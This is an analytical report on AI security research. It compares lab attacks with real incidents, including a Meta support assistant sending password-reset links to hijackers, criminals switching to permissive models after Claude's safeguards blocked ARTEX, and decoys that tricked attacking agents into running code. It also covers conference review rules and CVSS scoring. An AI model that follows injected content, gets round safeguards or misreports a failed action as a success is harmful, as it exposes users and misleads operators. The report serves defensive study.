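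A smaller contest suggests that extra defences can make attacks harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day event run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, in which 217 active players faced 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, and multi-step defences caused the most difficulty. Defences may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks differed in other ways and some players may have run out of time. The third of players who solved the last task would still be a large number of successful attackers for a product to face.

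### The Instagram accounts

Meta's support assistant for Instagram could send people who were locked out of their accounts a link to reset their password. In 2026, hackers asked it to send links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses. The software around the model didn't check these requests, and the assistant sent the links.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats this as a prompt injection, in which the model failed to tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, instead states that the assistant "worked properly", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

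Meta has an interest in describing the problem as an ordinary bug, but its explanation fits the facts fairly well. The assistant's job was to send reset links, so the hackers didn't have to hide instructions in anything it read or get it to do something it had been trained to refuse. The Decoder also concludes that the product needed a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address. A model better at spotting suspicious requests might have prevented some of the takeovers, but a working address check would have stopped this method whatever the model did.

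The product also compared the user's location with the account holder's, but the hackers could make themselves appear to be in the right region. According to The Decoder, they fooled an automated identity check with AI-generated videos made from the victims' public photos. The attack therefore had to get past protections that most laboratory tests leave out.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. Some attackers may have known about the flaw even earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Anyone who took the lack of reported attacks during those 44 days as evidence that the assistant was safe would have been wrong.

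SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the total is an upper bound because some people who used the reset links may have been the accounts' real owners. Meta also left out accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The total therefore can't show whether the hackers could get around this protection, as Engadget and The Decoder reported, or could log in only where it was off, as Meta said in its letter. If Meta is right, the last effective protection was a setting that many users had not turned on, much like the sandbox in OpenClaw.

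Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the links it had issued and promised to fix the address check before bringing it back. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company was also checking its other chatbots. The case is unusually strong evidence of harm from a live AI product. It also points to a gap in laboratory testing, because a benchmark that measures whether a model resists malicious instructions would probably have missed the fault that allowed the takeovers.

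### Attackers who avoid the protected model

Criminals also use AI models as tools, and they can choose the ones with the fewest protections. ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026, directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using it around the world since at least August. They took the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

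ARTEX doesn't include a model, so each operator connects one. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that security company Check Point's research arm, Check Point Research, found ten ARTEX installations with accidentally exposed databases. Three of them were set up with American models. The only time the researchers saw a model's safeguards intervene, an operator was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

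The safeguards worked, but the attacker could continue without a jailbreak. This supports the argument that testing a model with its safeguards off can be a realistic way to study what criminals could do with AI. However, ten installations are a small sample, and their operators had carelessly left them open.

An attack can also involve many AI actions without achieving its goal. One operator gave 292 objectives to ARTEX in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings without further instructions, but the campaign earned nothing. In some cases, the agents mistook a successful response from a website for a successful theft.

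Security companies have put decoys on the internet to see how attackers target AI systems. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* argues that AI security researchers spend too much time studying attacks they invented and too little watching real attackers. Its decoys imitated AI servers, agents and the software that connects them. The decoys attracted large-scale scanning, attempts to use their models for other people's AI work, and attacks on known software flaws. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* puts the total at nearly 10,000 attack attempts.

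Pillar Security's *Caught in the Wild* describes a decoy gateway for Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and connected directly to the gateway, where they tried to get around its login and sent it commands.

This evidence supports critics who think research concentrates too heavily on the model. However, the decoys were deliberately easy to find, and an attacker who can reach the surrounding software has little reason to attack the model. An outsider may be able to reach a company's email assistant only by sending an email, and decoys on the open internet wouldn't record that attack. Both companies also sell protection for AI systems. Their counts cover attempts, so they can't show how many attacks ordinary protections would stop.

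### Turning the tables on ARTEX

The security company NebuSec tested what happens when the system under attack tries to take over the attacking agent. The Japanese technology site @IT describes the test, which NebuSec published on 28 November 2026. NebuSec built decoys that looked like a business's internal systems and let ARTEX, running on either a DeepSeek model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attack them. The decoys contained files and code that could give NebuSec control of the environment where ARTEX was running.

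| Test | Successes |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 0 of 8 |
| Command injection | 0 of 17 |
| First six decoys, with the DeepSeek model | 18 of 18 |
| First six decoys, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 of 18 |
| A seventh decoy, in two versions | 8 of 8 |

In the 33 successful runs with the first six decoys, NebuSec gained full administrative control of the container, the isolated environment that held ARTEX. The fastest run took 27 seconds.

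The decoys used three different methods, so the results don't simply show that prompt injection failed and ordinary software flaws succeeded. One decoy exploited a flaw in a tool that ARTEX used, and worked in all six runs. Another relied on files that run code when a program opens them in the usual way. The third depended on the agent's judgement. It offered working passwords and access to other systems as a reason to investigate, and the agent ran unfamiliar code even though it recognised the danger. Nobody directly ordered the agent to run the code, but the attacker influenced its decision through what it read.

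Direct injection failed in all eight independent tries, but eight is too few to rule out a substantial success rate. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 37%, and an attacker who kept revising the injection might do better.

Still, the result shows that resistance to prompt injection can be a misleading measure of an agent's security. If NebuSec had tried only direct injections, ARTEX would have looked safe. The test also casts doubt on some critics' assumption that real systems have the baseline protections missing from academic tests. ARTEX ran all its agents in one container with full administrative rights and unrestricted internet access. The same container held the passwords for its database and the keys to its AI models. The agents didn't share warnings immediately, so one sometimes opened a dangerous file after another had recorded a warning about it.

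NebuSec recommends handling files from a target in a separate, disposable sandbox without administrative rights, passwords or unrestricted network access. Those measures would limit the damage from all three methods, including the one that relied on the agent's judgement, but NebuSec did not measure by how much.

The 92% success rate applies to traps that NebuSec designed around ARTEX's weaknesses, so it isn't an estimate of how often a typical target could counterattack. ARTEX is also a recent hacking tool, and a company selling an agent to businesses may protect it more carefully.

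NebuSec also put its decoys on the public internet from 15 November to test them on agents run by other people. On 30 November it recorded five confirmed sessions in which it could run commands on a visitor's system, two on ARTEX and three on an agent program it couldn't identify. This confirms that the method can work outside the laboratory, but with less serious results. None of the five sessions had administrative rights, and NebuSec couldn't tell which action by the visiting agent had let it in.

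## How venues, reviewers and vendors judge an attack

Researchers who attack a live product have to deal with its protections, but those who build their own test can leave them out. Which approach they choose depends partly on what reviewers will accept. Academic security research appears mainly at conferences, and each publishes a call for papers with instructions on what to include.

### What the leading conferences require

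For its 2027 meeting, USENIX Security requires papers on the security of machine learning to include a threat model that describes the attacker, the parts of the system exposed to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. ACM CCS asks for the same information in its 2026 *Call for Papers*. It also asks for threat models "that could occur in practice" and experiments that match the scenario used to justify the paper.

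The requirement's four parts do not include the target's protections. Suppose a team jailbreaks five open-weight models with no filters around them. The attacker is anyone who can type a prompt, and the exposed part is the model. The team can point to the five models to show that the attack is general, and to its low cost to show that it is practical. The team could meet the requirement without testing a filter or mentioning that products have them. A demanding reviewer might ask about filters under "practical", but neither conference's rule explains the word.

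ACM CCS also rules out papers that only present collections of examples or trial-and-error probes. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases from two weeks of open-ended probing, so it might not have met this standard, however realistic its setup was.

IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, puts more emphasis on disclosure. Authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system must report it by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions, unless the organisers allow more time. Reviewers can treat a failure to disclose as a reason for rejection. This rule has little effect on papers that attack only models the researchers trained themselves. The submission rules in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* also have no equivalent of the four-part threat model, although the conference lists novel attacks on machine-learning systems as a topic.

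| Conference | What an AI attack paper must show | Code, data and other materials | Telling the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Four-part threat model | Must share them or explain why not | No fixed deadline; an ethics appendix is recommended |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Four-part threat model, plausible in practice | Must share them or explain why not | An example of how to reduce harm, in an ethics appendix |
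| IEEE S&P 2027 | A clear application to security or privacy | Strongly encouraged | Required by the deadline for answering reviewers |

Under its rules on shared materials, ACM CCS may require authors to provide configuration files, which could indirectly show which safeguards the researchers switched off. The files would not show how many operators switch off the same ones.

The conferences give less help to researchers who want to repeat an old attack on a better-protected system. USENIX Security's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "No Replication submissions" among its main changes. A study like the road tests of altered traffic signs could still qualify as original research because it also explained why the attacks failed, but simply re-running an earlier jailbreak with a standard filter in place might not. By contrast, RAISE's *Workshop on Real-world AI Security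 and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems*, held with a European security conference in 2026, invited negative findings and studies of the gap between academic assumptions and practice.

IEEE S&P publishes a short review with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can reply. Reviewers could therefore keep accepting valuable tests of bare models and use the review to warn readers that these tests don't show what happens with ordinary protections in place.

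### The stricter test for defences

Researchers who propose a defence are expected to test it against an attacker who knows how it works. This norm grew out of research on adversarial examples, where many early defences seemed to work because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow. The models still made the same kinds of mistakes, but the attacks no longer had a useful signal for finding them.

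In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this effect, which they called obfuscated gradients, in seven of nine defences due to appear at one machine-learning conference. They adjusted their attacks and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the 2018 paper also argued against limiting the attacker's computing power, for example to a few thousand steps. A 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues gave authors and reviewers a checklist for testing defences. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defences whose designers had tried to use adaptive attacks.

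This record is a good reason to distrust a defence tested only against old attacks, and the newer tests by Nasr and colleagues show that the problem persists with language models. But Eykholt and colleagues argue that the norm has made reviewers suspect, even without evidence of a flaw, that authors didn't try hard enough to break their own defence. Authors have too little time during review to run enough new attacks to satisfy the reviewers, so the paper is likely to be rejected, which gives researchers less reason to work on defences.

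It is hard to tell how often this happens, because conferences keep submissions confidential. Running the missing attack would also have proved some of those suspicions correct.

### More attack papers than defence papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance between attack and defence research. Zhang took 16 papers that each survey one area of AI security or privacy and classified the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The average ratio for 15 other surveys with usable counts was 2.15 to 1.

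These ratios depend heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. One of the 16 papers, on attacks that don't need access to a model's internals, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the overall ratio of attack to defence papers is 1.40. Without the first paper it falls to 1.10, and without the second it rises to 1.92.

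The average of 2.15 also depends on how it is calculated. If one survey had twice as many attacks as defences and another of the same size had half as many, their average ratio would be 1.25, even though together they would contain equal numbers of attacks and defences. Adding up all the papers in the 15 surveys gives a ratio of about 1.7.

Among the cited papers, attacks outnumber defences by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security, 3 to 1 at IEEE S&P, 2.33 to 1 at NDSS and 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS. Defences slightly outnumber attacks at the large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Zhang takes this as a sign that security conferences favour attacks, but researchers may also choose to send new attacks to security conferences and new ways of training robust models to machine-learning ones. Acceptance rates for each type of paper would help to separate these explanations, but the study covers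 only published papers.

Zhang argues that attack papers are easier to publish because one success under favourable conditions is enough. One of Zhang's cases is gradient inversion, which reconstructs private data from model updates. These attacks often work best on a batch of one example, while reviewers expect a defence to work under a much wider range of conditions. Zhang takes such cases from earlier surveys and does not measure how many attack papers left out standard protections.

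A field has good reasons to study attacks first. Researchers can't design a useful defence until they know what it has to stop, and some attack papers show that a threat is weaker than others thought. Zhang accepts this, but replies that several areas already have years of attack research. The gap between attack and defence papers also widened from 2017 to 2022. If it existed only because the field was young, it might have narrowed. It appears to narrow after 2022, but surveys take time to cite new work, so the later figures are unreliable.

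Another objection is that defences already exist but are hard to get into products, because they can slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware. If so, engineering work to make existing defences usable might do more good than more defence papers. Zhang partly agrees and calls for realistic tests of defences and clearer routes into deployment, but does not propose specific rules for conferences or funders. The Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds and USENIX Security helps to award, requires winners to provide a working prototype, so it already rewards some of the engineering that Zhang thinks the field undervalues.

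### Defences that companies don't publish

Zhang also points out that the published record may be misleading about what companies do. An academic who breaks a product can publish the result, but the company that protects the product has little reason to describe its defences in similar detail. The literature could therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if companies routinely used effective ones.

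This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the number of attack papers to judge how well companies protect their systems. Zhang's main sample has 644 attacks and 518 defences. If companies had 300 comparable unpublished defences, adding them would bring the defences to 818, more than the number of attacks. But companies' own security teams also find and fix flaws without publishing the attacks, so including everything that companies keep private could move the ratio either way.

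Customers may also not use an unpublished defence, or it may not work. Even a well-documented protection may be rare in practice, as the settings OpenClaw users choose show. Unpublished defences are therefore a good reason not to treat attack papers as a survey of real systems, but weak evidence that those systems are safe.

### Whether attack papers should test standard protections

If researchers have to test defences against the attacks users might meet, they could also be expected to test attacks against the protections targets might have. Defence researchers have repeatedly reached wrong conclusions by testing against conveniently weak attacks, and testing a jailbreak only on a model with no filter carries a similar risk.

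For some systems, the extra work would be modest. Zhu and colleagues tested nine mechanisms in up to six coding agents. Their 2,500 trials took 589 hours of agent time, or about 14 minutes each. At that rate, another 100 trials to test one more protection would take about 24 hours, or less if several ran at once. All ten earlier studies of coding agents in their comparison measured attack success, but none switched the products' own protections on and off as Zhu and colleagues did.

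The duty would be harder to apply when a protection is secret or when operators disagree about what is standard. Reviewers could always ask for an attack to be tested against one more filter, just as they can ask for a defence to be tested against one more attack. The extra testing might make a paper that gives early warning of a new weakness miss a conference deadline, even though the protections tested will have changed by the time the paper appears.

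A badly designed testing requirement could also make the evidence worse. If it required researchers to test only the original attack, and not one adapted to the protections, the protections would often look better than they are. And if reviewers treat a blocked attack as a failed paper, researchers have a reason to test against a weak filter or leave out their results against a strong one. The published attacks would then be the ones that succeeded, and readers would learn little about how often protections work.

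The two duties also support different claims. A paper that proposes a defence usually claims that it will stop attacks its authors haven't seen, so they need to search hard for an attack that defeats it. A paper that makes only an existence claim needs no such search, as long as it states which protections were missing. When a paper makes claims about products, reviewers have good reason to ask for tests with protections on, and they should be willing to accept the paper even if the protections stop the attack.

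### How vulnerability scores account for local protections

Conventional computer security has to combine a general description of a flaw with facts about a particular organisation. CVSS, the standard severity scale, does this with two scores. The base score describes the flaw itself, and assessors are supposed to assume the product has whatever configuration the attack needs, even if few customers use that configuration. An organisation can then calculate an environmental score that accounts for its own protections and how much it has to lose.

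EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, shows how the two scores differ. The National Vulnerability Database gave it a base score of 7.5. In version 3.1 of CVSS, this is the score for a flaw that seriously compromises confidentiality, has no other effect, and is easy to exploit over a network without an account or any action by the user. For this kind of flaw, the formula is approximately

6.42 × *C* + 4.57 × *U*, rounded up to one decimal place.

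*C* is 0.56 for a serious loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for a limited one. *U* is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 if they do. An organisation that considers confidentiality especially important multiplies *C* by 1.5.

Suppose several companies use an assistant with a similar flaw but configure it differently.

| Company's situation | *C* | *U* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
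| No extra protection (same as the base score) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 7.5 |
| A user must approve anything the assistant sends out | 0.56 | 0.62 | 6.5 |
| The assistant can read only files of little value | 0.22 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| Both protections | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4.3 |
| No extra protection and unusually sensitive files | 0.84 | 0.85 | 9.3 |

The flaw is the same in every row, but local conditions can raise or lower its score. The base score may be too high for the company with both protections but not for the one with unusually sensitive files. Version 4.0, published in 2023, calculates scores differently but still separates the flaw from its environment.

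CVSS is less helpful for protections that work only some of the time. A company might account for a content filter by changing the attack's complexity from low to high, which would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.9 whether the filter caught half of all attacks or 99% of them. Copilot had an injection classifier when Aim Security attacked it, yet the 7.5 score treats the attack as low complexity. The score is based on the method that eventually worked and doesn't account for how many attempts the classifier might have stopped.

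An attack paper could adopt CVSS's separation without using its scores, by reporting the result on the bare system first and then the result with each protection. Operators could then look for the setup closest to their own. Success rates would describe a filter's effect better than CVSS's two levels of complexity.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors also decide which reports count, and they use different criteria. In the email example at the beginning, a researcher testing the model alone would record a success before the user had clicked "send". Microsoft, which looks for a security impact, could reasonably answer that no data had left the mailbox, and OpenClaw's maintainers might ask which barrier had failed. In Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers, by contrast, the model's answers alone could count as a vulnerability.

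A vendor's refusal to accept a report is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. The vendor may just expect the customer to prevent the attack. For example, a company that shares an OpenClaw gateway among people who don't trust one another is still exposed, even if the maintainers close the report. Vendors also benefit from defining vulnerabilities narrowly, because they then have fewer flaws to fix and announce.

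A fix is more informative because it confirms that the attack affected the product, but it also makes the original result out of date, as happened with EchoLeak. IEEE S&P's disclosure rule will often have this effect, because vendors hear about a flaw months before the conference. To interpret a published attack properly, readers need to know when the researchers ran it and whether the vendor has changed the product since.

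### What a paper needs for a prevalence claim

A paper that claims an attack threatens many deployed systems should state at least the following:

- **Versions and dates.** The paper should identify the exact model and product, since both can change without a change of name. Most of the language-model papers that Evertz and colleagues audited left the model version unclear. Zhu and colleagues kept dated copies of the products' documentation and recorded which version of the source code they had examined.
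- **Default settings.** Readers need to know what the product does before anyone changes it, including protections that are present but switched off.
- **Departures from the defaults and from the vendor's advice.** These are separate comparisons, because a vendor may advise customers to turn on a protection that it ships turned off. The paper should also explain why a real operator might make the same changes.
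- **Results with each standard protection on.** Researchers should change one protection at a time, then test common combinations. They should report both the original attack and one adapted to the protection, along with how much harmless work the system can still do.
- **The share of deployments that resemble each setup.** The paper should explain how the researchers found these deployments and which kinds they could have missed.

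The last item is usually the hardest to obtain, but even a modest sample can be useful. In an invented example, an attack succeeds in 60% of attempts on the default setup, 20% with a filter and 5% with both a filter and user confirmation. The researchers examine a random sample of 200 deployments and find 140 with the default setup, 40 with a filter and 20 with both protections. The estimated average success rate is

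0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 46.5%.

If the three success rates are accurate, the limited sample size makes the average uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Without the sample, the researchers could say only that the average is between 5% and 60%, and even that would assume every deployment has one of the three setups.
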